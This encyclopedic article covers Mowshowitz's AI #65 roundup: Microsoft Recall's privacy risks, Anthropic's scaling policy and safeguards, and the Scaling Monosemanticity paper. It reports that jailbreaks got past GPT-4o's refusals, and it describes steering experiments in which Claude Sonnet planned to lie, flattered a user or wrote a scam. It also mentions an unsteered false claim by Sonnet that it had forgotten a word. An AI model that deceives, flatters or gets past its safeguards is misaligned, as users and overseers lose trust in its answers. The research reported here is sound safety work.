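# "AI #65: I Spy With My AI": Microsoft Recall, Scaling Monosemanticity and OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024

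## The roundup of 23 May 2024: what it covered and what it put off

*AI #65: I Spy With My AI* is the 23 May 2024 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news, published on his Substack newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The title refers to its section on Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft had announced three days earlier. Recall frequently saves images of the screen and lets users search them in plain language. In the same week, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a paper on the inner workings of one of them, and the news site Vox published leaked documents on how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept departing staff from criticising it. Mowshowitz left nearly all of his coverage of the paper and the documents for later posts.

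Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes about AI more or less full time. In the podcast episode *#184* (2024), Rob Wiblin introduced him as someone who had spent as much time as almost anybody following the field in detail over the previous two years. The series has kept a steady pace, with *AI #117* (2025) coming out a year and 52 issues after AI #65. An audio reading of that later issue lasts 119 minutes.

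Most of an issue consists of short items under recurring headings, such as "They Took Our Jobs" and "The Quest for Sane Regulation", which also appear in the contents of Mowshowitz's *AI #55*. An item usually opens with a link or a quotation, often a post on X, followed by a few words to several paragraphs of Mowshowitz's comments. Readers can see exactly what he is reacting to, but often not when it was written, which causes trouble with one pair of forecasts in AI #65.

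When a subject is too big for this format, he moves it to a separate post, as he did with a California AI bill at the time of *AI #62* (2024). In the week of AI #65 he split off four posts, including "OpenAI: Exodus", on the resignations at OpenAI.

### The fortnight, and the eight postponed matters

- **14 May:** Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team with him, resigned.
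- **17 May:** Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements.
- **18 May:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X for the terms on equity.
- **20 May:** Microsoft announced Recall. Anthropic published reflections on its safety policy.
- **21 May:** Anthropic published "Scaling Monosemanticity". The California Senate passed the AI bill SB 1047.
- **22 May:** Piper published a second report, based on leaked OpenAI documents.
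- **23 May:** Mowshowitz published AI #65.
- **27 May:** He published "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", on the Anthropic paper.
- **28 May:** He published "OpenAI: Fallout", on the exit agreements and what followed.

Mowshowitz called it the busiest two weeks since he began the updates, and described AI #65 as the "middle third" of the material. He opened by listing eight matters he would not try to cover, and guessed that at least six would get their own posts.

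| Postponed matter | His comment on 23 May | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Chuck Schumer's report on AI policy | He wanted to read the full text first | Own post |
| The economist Tyler Cowen's claim that the AI safety movement died in May 2024 | He wanted to finish Schumer first | Full post written, then shelved for a short summary |
| The AI summit in Seoul | Very little news from it | No post |
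| Anthropic's interpretability paper | "no time to read it yet" | Own post |
| Google DeepMind's new scaling policy | Unambitious by first reports; he reserved judgement | Post due the next day |
| OpenAI's model spec, its rules for how models should behave | A solid first step, from what he had seen | No post |
| Most of the fallout at OpenAI | It looked bad "on many fronts" | Own post, with more to come |
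| Miscellaneous papers and reports | No time yet | Not itemised |

AI #65 covers Recall in a full section and the Anthropic paper in one line, where Mowshowitz says the paper might be a big deal in a good way. It also has a short news item on the exit agreements. A source had told him that OpenAI was going to change its exit documents, and that the company had assured employees it had never taken back equity they had already earned. Mowshowitz had also asked people at AI companies to come forward if they were not bound by a non-disparagement clause, and one employee of DeepMind and one of Anthropic had done so.

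### GPT-4o and SB 1047

On 13 May, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model that it also offered to free users. Mowshowitz suspected that the company had sacrificed some text quality for speed and had tuned the model to win the public head-to-head comparisons that rank chatbots. He also quoted Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In its informal trial on 50 kinds of harmful request, common jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) worked well on GPT-4o but did little against other leading models. The immediate harm did not worry him, since nobody could do anything very dangerous with a model of that strength, but the sign of weak control did. He wrote that a safety department's first job is to stop today's models from doing what the company has decided they must not do.

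SB 1047 had just passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1. Under the bill, the developer of a model more capable than any yet released would have had to test it for catastrophic risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and be able to shut the model down as long as it remained in the developer's possession. Only the state's attorney general could have sued. Mowshowitz thought most of the bill was very good but saw one potentially fatal flaw in its definition of a "derivative" model. Read literally, the text let a developer declare its new model a derivative of somebody else's open model and pass all its duties to whoever had released the original. He proposed that anyone who added more than a set amount of computing power in further training should take on those duties.

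Legislators later amended the bill to include a threshold of that kind, and both houses passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A lighter law, SB 53, followed in 2025 and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

### Anthropic's scaling policy and the objection to ASL-3

Anthropic already had such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy requires the company to have a specified set of safeguards ready. Each set is called an "AI Safety Level", or ASL. In May 2024 Anthropic was operating at ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what a search engine or textbook allows, or that show low-level autonomous abilities.

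Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the policy as five commitments. The company would publish the "red line" capabilities that its current safeguards could not handle. It would test for them, and treat a model as having them if the tests could not rule them out. It would build the ASL-3 standard, and pause training or deployment if a model reached those capabilities before the standard was ready. Before doing anything that required ASL-3, it would publish the next set of red lines, for ASL-4. It would also have its board and disinterested experts check its compliance.

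Anthropic planned several layers of protection against misuse. It would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, using human ratings of its answers and a written set of principles. Separate models called classifiers would screen prompts, answers and whole conversations, and staff would patch jailbreaks as they were discovered. Other controls would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic acknowledged that ASL-3 would not be enough for capabilities that could help states or state-backed groups.

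This plan made Mowshowitz "sigh and frown". He pointed out that nobody had ever made such a system work, and that if the combination was going to work later, it ought to work already. Yet every major model, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, had well-known jailbreaks that let a user do anything. As a test, he suggested that Anthropic name one thing Claude must never do, too complex for a simple text filter to catch, and then let people bet on how long it would take to break and compete for a prize for breaking it. The thought of "the same thing only more of it" for ASL-4 terrified him.

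The weak step in this argument is inferring from existing models how the planned system would perform. The jailbreaks of 2024 beat whatever protections companies were using at the time, and Anthropic was still researching the classifiers that the planned system would rely on heavily. But the burden of proof was on Anthropic, which had not presented a test of the whole system.

Anthropic kept to the plan. In October 2024 it described four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It switched them on in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The accompanying *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards met the standard and warns that new weaknesses would emerge. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that ASL-3 had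 "proved feasible" and credited increasingly accurate classifiers. It had also run a bug bounty with hundreds of participants, which is close to the contest Mowshowitz had asked for.

That verdict is Anthropic's own. It applies to a much narrower problem than jailbreaks in general, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons for people with fairly modest resources. Within those limits, the layered approach did better than Mowshowitz expected.

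### How the forecasts turned out

Mowshowitz cited a 25% prediction-market probability of ASL-3 by the end of 2024 to show that Anthropic had little time. The figure seems to come from a market he had set up on Manifold, where people bet play money. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved to "no". The following year's version, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved to "yes" on 23 May 2025, just after Claude Opus 4 came out and exactly a year after AI #65.

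Some traders objected because Anthropic had called the new safeguards precautionary. It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, only that it could no longer rule this out. One trader replied that a model that must have ASL-3 precautions is an ASL-3 model. The policy of May 2024 supports that reading, since it required Anthropic to act as if a capability were present whenever tests could not exclude it. The "yes" is less certain as a claim about what Opus 4 could do.

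Two more forecasts came from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. He gave "maybe 50% odds" that ASL-3 would arrive within 6 to 9 months, and about 85% that within 6 to 18 months language models would be able to work through most open-source code and find vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz included both without a date. Clinton had posted them on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He mentioned an August 2023 Google article that Google had "since" updated "in December", so he must have written between December 2023 and 23 May 2024.

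His nine months ended in February 2025 at the latest. Opus 4 came three months after that, which doesn't count much against a forecast of 50%.

The 85% forecast, whose window closed sometime between June and November 2025, is harder to score. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 validated serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. By April a newer model, Claude Mythos, had found unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Anthropic said models had been unable to find any nontrivial flaw until some months before, in an account discussed on the forum Tildes under the title *Claude Mythos Preview*. That would put the change near the end of Clinton's window or a little after it. The change may have come earlier, though, because the security company Aisle reproduced the Mythos finds with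 older, cheaper public models, according to Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026). Schneier added that turning a flaw into an attack is a separate and harder task, but Clinton's forecast was only about finding flaws.

The claim about "most open source code" remains unproven. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, noted that models do best on widely used projects resembling their training data, and that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms Mythos raised. Clinton was right about the direction, but his date was probably a few months too early. In June 2026 he made a new prediction that advanced hacking abilities could reach models with downloadable weights within 7 to 10 months, in early 2027, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026).

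The last forecast was about whether Meta would release the weights of Llama-3 405B, its largest model. An anonymous account on X had claimed that it would not, and blamed SB 1047 among other things. Mowshowitz found no evidence for this, saw that a Manifold market still put the chance of release at 86%, and concluded that somebody was trying to discredit the bill. Meta published the weights on 23 July 2024, as Llama 3.1 405B.

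### What became of the commitment to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two more years. It had no occasion to use it in 2024. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked forecasters whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model over dangerous capabilities before 2025, and none of them did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the commitment, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains.

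Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence that others should act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. Williams and Freund also report the argument that a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a motive not to notice that it has.

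How much was lost depends on how firm the promise had been. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, under which Anthropic could relax its safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones. In May 2024, however, that clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it later. Because the clause was still narrow, and the summary that Mowshowitz quoted in AI #65 did not mention it, people had good reason to take the pause for a binding commitment.

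Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to accept it, mainly because it also made Anthropic publish more: regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a list of non-binding safety goals. They would also rather the company be candid than make a promise it would not keep. Even so, they expect that dropping the commitment to pause will make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have alarmed the public in a way that a document cannot.

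Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) criticizes this timetable for not matching model releases. The ASL-3 safeguards stay in force. ASL-4, which Mowshowitz had worried about, never became a full standard. Anthropic published further capability thresholds in March 2025, before it activated ASL-3, but never clearly defined the safeguards to go with them. Version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, confirms that the company may still pause whenever it thinks fit.

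## Microsoft Recall: a searchable record of everything on the screen

Microsoft designed Recall for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models on the machine itself. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* described the daily frustration of trying to find something you know you have already seen on your PC. Windows 10 had a similar feature called Timeline, which Microsoft dropped in 2021, but it didn't take continuous snapshots. Ars Technica's *New Windows AI feature records everything you’ve done on your PC* (2024) pointed out that a Mac program called Rewind already logged its users' activity for later playback.

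### How the first version worked

While someone used the computer, Recall saved an image of the screen, which Microsoft called a snapshot, every five seconds if something had changed since the previous one. Software on the PC then extracted the text from each snapshot and added it to an index on the same drive, which also covered what the images showed. The user searched by typing or speaking a description. In Microsoft's example, typing "goat cheese pizza" would find a recipe seen earlier in the day and might also return lasagna as a looser match. Text matches and visual matches were listed separately. Opening a result showed the snapshot, from which the user could copy text or, in many cases, return to the original web page or document.

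Users could delete individual snapshots or everything from a chosen period, pause recording until midnight, and list apps and websites for Recall to leave out. The website filter worked only in certain browsers. Recall automatically skipped copy-protected material, such as films, and private browsing windows in those browsers. But Microsoft acknowledged in its FAQ that Recall would "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers", a line that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont highlighted and Mowshowitz quoted.

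Recall required a drive of at least 256 GB. (AI #65 gives 225 GB, which seems to be a slip.) On a drive of that size it used up to 25 GB by default, and on drives of 1 TB or more it used up to 150 GB. When the space ran out, it deleted the oldest snapshots. According to Ars Technica, 25 GB held about three months of snapshots, or roughly 280 MB a day. One image every five seconds over an eight-hour day would be 5,760 images of about 48 KB each, which is very small for a picture of a full screen. Recall saved nothing while the screen stayed the same, so the real images were probably fewer and larger.

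### Why local storage was not enough

People arguing about Recall often treated three separate questions as one: whether the data left the machine, whether it was safe on the machine, and whether the user had chosen to record it. In May 2024 Microsoft had a good answer only to the first.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that sending the data to a central server would cross a line. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that all the processing was local. Beaumont, one of the harshest critics, ran the pre-release software and agreed that it was. The journalist Zac Bowden, quoted in Willison (2024), said many people still didn't believe the promise would last. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media (2024) objected that although local storage removes some of the risk, the computer is still monitoring its user in great detail.

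Beaumont thought Microsoft was wrong about Recall's safety. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he explained that encrypting the drive helps if a burglar takes the laptop. But once the owner has logged in, Windows decrypts the files for any software the owner is running, including malware. Recall kept its text in an ordinary, readable database, and Beaumont reported that he could also access it from a second account on the same computer.

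He then tried a common type of password-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then his Recall data had been stolen. The text was quick to steal because several days' worth came to only about 90 KB, roughly one ten-thousandth of the space the images from the same days would take up, based on the figures above.

Defenders of Recall replied that a computer running a hacker's code is already compromised. Beaumont answered that Recall would let the hacker steal far more. Password-stealing malware runs automatically on large numbers of computers, and with Recall it could have collected everything each victim had looked at. That would include other people's information. An insurance clerk's PC, for example, would hold customers' records, which a thief could copy without the insurer noticing. This is a good answer, though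 his test showed only what Microsoft was about to ship, before any customer had the feature. Beaumont withheld the technical details so that Microsoft could fix it.

Recall was on unless the buyer clicked through the options to disable it while setting up the computer. Microsoft called it an "optional experience", which Beaumont described as "wordsmithing". The BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* repeated Microsoft's phrase.

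The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked Microsoft what safeguards it had. In a statement reported in Silicon UK's *Microsoft Recall Triggers Enquiry From UK Data Regulator*, it said companies must assess and reduce risks to people's rights before bringing a product to market. The Irish regulator, Microsoft's main privacy enforcer in the EU, told Fortune (2024) that it had also contacted the company. Both regulators were asking for information and had not found that Microsoft broke the law.

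Keeping Recall's data on the computer gives little protection against malware, or against a violent partner, who may live in the same house and know the PIN. Such a partner would look for messages to a lawyer or a shelter, and Recall makes those searchable. Privacy specialists had told Beaumont that they were extremely worried about this.

Local storage offers only partial protection in court cases. Microsoft cannot hand over snapshots it does not have, but a court can still order the computer's owner to produce them. Recall may have saved three months of screen images that would otherwise never have existed.

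Recall also affected the privacy of people who sent messages to its users. Beaumont found that messages set to delete themselves stayed in the recipient's Recall database. The sender had not agreed to this, had no setting to prevent it and would probably never know. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* quotes a warning from 22 May that this could expose journalists' confidential sources to oppressive governments.

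### Mowshowitz's argument that people would accept it

Mowshowitz shared most of these worries. He hoped Recall would at least be opt-in, and he would not have trusted a Windows update to leave it off. Even so, he expected a great many people to use it.

He first argued that, with a full record of your work, you could ask an AI about anything you had seen and give it increasingly complex tasks, because it would already have the context. He thought this was "very clearly The Way", leaving aside the "obvious horrendous downsides" and assuming the AI was good.

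He then claimed that almost everyone will give up privacy and security for a small convenience, "such as easier access to cute pictures of cats", and that yelling at them about it is known not to work. He wasn't sure they were being foolish, since obscurity gives a fair amount of protection to a person nobody is targeting. So if Recall is useful, many people will accept it, and those who refuse will begin to stand out. He asked how long it would be before refusing looked suspicious, and before the law required this kind of recording, perhaps at first only in industries like finance.

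He gave his readers three options:

- Turn Recall on, and accept that anyone who gets into the computer, from a criminal to the FBI to your spouse, "fully owns you". Keep the most sensitive things off the screen as far as you can.
- Treat the computer as already compromised. Never type a password on it, and use another device for anything private.
- Turn Recall off and make sure that the machine cannot use it.

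He expected the first to be popular and thought the third was viable. He guessed that almost nobody would pick the second, except perhaps for a gaming PC. He did not recommend any of them.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had a very different reaction to the launch. He called it "one of the most compelling events I’ve attended in a long time" and, as Mowshowitz noted, did not mention privacy or security. Mowshowitz did not dispute how attractive the product could be, but he also raised those risks.

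Two weeks after AI #65, criticism had led Microsoft to change Recall. The premise about yelling is true enough of users, but it doesn't account for pressure on the company.

### What Microsoft changed

On 7 June 2024 Microsoft announced that Recall would be opt-in. *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) attributed the change to "a clear signal" from customers. Users would also have to set up Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and pass that check each time they opened the record. Recall would decrypt snapshots only after the check, and Microsoft had also encrypted the search index.

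On 13 June Microsoft cancelled the general preview planned for the 18th and said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. It promised them the preview "in the coming weeks", but then postponed it until October and later delayed it again, as ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports.

In September the company published a much more thorough redesign. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a sealed area of the computer's memory, called an enclave, that even an administrator cannot read. Recall encrypts every snapshot, and a security chip protects the keys and ties them to one user's sign-in. Searches run inside the enclave, and only the results leave it. Permission expires after a while, and Recall limits the rate of requests, so that malware cannot easily extract the record once the user has unlocked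 it.

Users could now remove Recall altogether. A filter for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers was on by default. A Microsoft team had spent months attacking the design to test it, and an outside security company had tested it too.

Recall became generally available in April 2025, almost a year after it was announced, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft Recall finally launches for AI PC users*. By then Microsoft had fixed the most obvious faults, including the readable database and Recall being on by default. Protecting users from a violent partner was harder. Setting up Recall required a face or fingerprint, but a PIN still worked afterwards as a fallback, so a partner who knew the PIN could probably get in. The redesign also did nothing for people who wrote to a Recall user and had never agreed to have their messages recorded.

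*Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Signal, the encrypted messaging app, stopped Recall from capturing its messages. Signal's Windows app marks its window as copy-protected, much as a film service would, and Recall does not store copy-protected material. This protects the sender even if the recipient has turned Recall on, but it works only in apps whose developers add it.

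### Tests of the new version

The filter for sensitive information worked inconsistently. Tom's Hardware tested it in the preview that reached Windows Insiders in late 2024, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Recall Screenshots Credit Cards, Social Security Numbers* reproduces part of the result. The filter worked on two shopping sites, but Recall saved a card number typed into Notepad, even with the words "Capital One Visa" beside it. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* claims only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such data, and warns that parts of a blocked website can still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history or when another site embeds them.

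Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher who had also broken the original version, produced a more serious result. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* (2026), he accessed the released version's data from an ordinary Windows login, without administrator rights and without breaking the encryption. Microsoft answered that this was not a security bypass and that the feature was working as designed.

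Microsoft has a point, since Recall must decrypt the record for its owner, and in 2024 the company claimed only to restrict malware that waits for that moment. But this gives the owner little reassurance. Beaumont originally complained that software running under the owner's login could read what the owner had seen, and Hagenah's result suggests that this is now harder but still possible.

### Recall in 2026

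In early 2026 Bowden reported that Microsoft thought Recall had failed in its current form. His sources said the company was looking for ways to develop the idea and might drop the name, according to the passage quoted in Overclock3D's *We win?*. Microsoft had not confirmed this. Microsoft's help page *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* labels the feature a preview. The brand Recall launched with is also disappearing. In *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*, Giret (2026) found that Microsoft had not used the brand to market its latest Surface computers.

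Microsoft is also testing an alternative to Recall under the names Project Pantheon and Context Vault. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* (2026) describes it as an app that users must install from the Microsoft Store. It takes no automatic snapshots, and users add each item by hand, which gives them far more choice than Recall did. But WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes it as a cloud program with no launch date yet, so data may leave the user's machine, which was less of a concern with Recall.

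Microsoft may still change Recall and release it more widely. In November, *Windows 11* (2026), a short item on the German investor site FinanzNachrichten, reported that the company apparently planned to do so, though this is weak evidence that its plans have changed.

None of this has fairly tested whether people will trade privacy for convenience. According to the BL:UF, under 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, so most users have never had the choice. The switch to opt-in also changed what Mowshowitz's prediction about human nature required. Under the original plan, people only had to be indifferent, because Recall would record anyone who ignored the setting. After June 2024, millions of people had to choose to turn it on. His prediction also assumed that Recall would be useful, and Microsoft's reported verdict doesn't show whether people disliked the recording or just didn't find much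 use for it.

There is little sign so far that people who refuse to use Recall face the pressure he expected. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Windows removes the feature by default from computers that a business manages. An employer can allow it, but under the rules announced in June 2024 only the employee can start the snapshots. However, Microsoft promotes Recall to its own staff as a "productivity booster", and managers can still ask employees to turn it on.

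### The forecast about phones

Mowshowitz also predicted that phones would do a version of this by default "within a few years", once they had the computing power, and he set up a prediction market on how soon it would happen. If he was right, Microsoft was taking much less of a risk than it seemed. Two and a half years later, the deadline has not clearly passed, and it is debatable what would count as "a version of this". A phone that searches screenshots its owner chose to take might qualify, but on a stricter reading the phone would have to keep recording without being asked.

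In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History for the ChatGPT app on the Mac. It turns a user's activity into a timeline that the AI can search and use to pick up unfinished work. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* (2026) reports that it logs clicks, typing and switches between apps, but does not capture the screen. Of the new products, it comes closest to the assistant Mowshowitz had in mind, one that knows what you have been doing. But it is off by default, as Recall now is, and "by default" looks like the part of his forecast most likely to fail.

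## Features inside Claude 3 Sonnet: how they were found and what they show

Anthropic can read every number inside its models, but it cannot tell from that alone what they mean. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model, into millions of components, many of which match a concept that people recognise. Anthropic researchers had done this eight months earlier with a tiny one-layer model, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. Anthropic published the paper on its website, and it did not appear on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, until May 2026. Mowshowitz discussed it at length in "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", the post he had put off.

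### Neurons, features and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers using small units called neurons. Looking at what makes each neuron active seldom explains how the model works, because a typical neuron is active in several unrelated contexts. This is probably because the model uses far more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so if it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers, and the directions overlap only slightly. Researchers call this superposition.

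A feature is one of these directions. It gives every number a weight, positive or negative, and each number counts towards many features. Mowshowitz's term "neuron clusters" is misleading because a neuron either belongs to a cluster or doesn't. Two features are close if the angle between their directions is small. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away.

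They also checked that the features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a feature, so it would be a poor substitute. Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that 0.3 is very high, since random data in his simulation did not reach 0.02. He is right that chance cannot explain a correlation of 0.3, but that does not make the neuron equivalent to the feature. In another test, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote explanations of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict when each would be active on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

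A linear probe is also a direction, but a researcher has to choose the concept first, then collect examples with and without it and compute a direction that separates them. The method in the Anthropic paper needs no labelled examples and produces millions of directions, including some that nobody would have thought to look for. Most of the work comes at the start, and the directions may not include the concept a researcher wants.

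### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool that finds the features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features. Call the activity at one token x. The autoencoder then has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

- Encoder: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ). This gives the strength of feature i, with negative values set to zero. Training sets the weights eᵢ and the constant aᵢ.
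- Decoder: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ. This multiplies each feature's decoder vector dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant b, to rebuild the activity.
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖, averaged over many tokens. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on each feature's strength times the length of its decoder vector, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

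Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) by using (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4, for a penalty of 7, or by using (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5. The error is zero either way, so the penalty favours the single feature. The example also has three directions in two dimensions, which is superposition on a very small scale.

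The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise training could double the vector to (1.2, 1.6), halve the strength to 2.5, and rebuild the same activity for half the penalty.

The penalty also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. If λ is 1, the loss in the example is lowest at a strength of 4.5 instead of 5, because the small error adds less to the loss than the extra half unit of strength would. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

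Anthropic's researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the model's activity halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and those features together explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity. In the largest, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

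Concepts that came up more often in text were much more likely to have their own feature. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest set had features for only about 60% of them. "Scaling Monosemanticity" estimates that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. Larger sets also split concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest set became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

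### What the tests found

To test the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. The feature was also active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

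Weak activations were much less specific. AIZI pointed out that, by Anthropic's grading, the median activation of the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. He estimated by eye from the graph that the name fits under 10% of activations, and compared it to calling water "the drowning liquid". A commenter replied that strong activations affect the model's output more, so it would be fairer to weight each activation by its strength. The paper makes a similar point.

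That is a good defence of the name, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. AIZI's example was shutting down an AI whenever its code-error feature is active. A low threshold would give constant false alarms. A high one would miss real errors, though it is hard to say how many, because the paper had no rigorous measure of how often a feature stays inactive when its concept is present.

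The researchers then tried steering the model with individual features. At every token, they split the model's activity into the part the autoencoder could rebuild and the remainder, set one feature in the rebuilt part to a chosen strength, left the remainder alone, and let the model continue. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed strength, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interesting results usually required strengths outside the normal range, but at around a hundred times a feature's observed maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

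The code-error feature is more impressive because the concept is abstract. It was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and other faults. When the researchers increased its activation on correct code, Sonnet invented an error message. When they set it to a negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug, and with a slight change to the prompt it rewrote the code correctly. Mowshowitz thought this could be useful if someone made it reliable. The researchers acknowledged that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt.

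In another experiment, the researchers asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which takes several steps to work out. They switched off active features one at a time and measured how much each change weakened the correct answer, Sacramento, relative to Albany. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked about his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

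The most active features were a poor guide to which ones mattered to the answer, and the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength. The experiment shows that Sonnet used these intermediate facts, but not the order in which it used them, because all the measurements came from the same layer. The paper also calls the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and reports that other prompts gave less revealing results.

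### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours later that week, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

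Anthropic stressed that it had changed only the activity inside the model while the model ran, without telling it to pretend or training it further. The demonstration was therefore good evidence that the feature affects what Sonnet writes, but it didn't show that steering is better than a prompt, which could also produce a chatbot obsessed with a bridge.

### From features to safety

The paper also reports features for deception, seeking power, sycophancy (flattering the user), scam emails and biological weapons. Several changed Sonnet's behaviour when the researchers artificially raised their activation. With a sycophancy feature set to five times its maximum, Sonnet told a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. With a secrecy feature at the same level, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Setting a scam-email feature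 to ten times its maximum made it write a scam it would normally have refused.

None of this shows that Claude deceives people in ordinary use. A model that has learned from human writing needs a concept of deception to follow a novel or a news story, and Mowshowitz said these features "have to exist". Sonnet lied in the experiments when researchers forced a feature well past any strength they had seen it reach. Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They were just as careful about the features for dangerous or self-aware AI that were active when someone asked Sonnet about itself, since a model might use such a feature to explain that it has no feelings.

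The paper does have one small example of Sonnet making a false statement without steering. When a user asked it to forget a word, Sonnet said it had, although it cannot do that. Increasing the activation of a feature for inner conflict, or of one for honesty, made Sonnet reveal the word. With the inner conflict feature, it also explained that it could not forget. This seemed strange to Mowshowitz, because such a user wants Sonnet to play along, but he came to agree that the original answer was dishonest.

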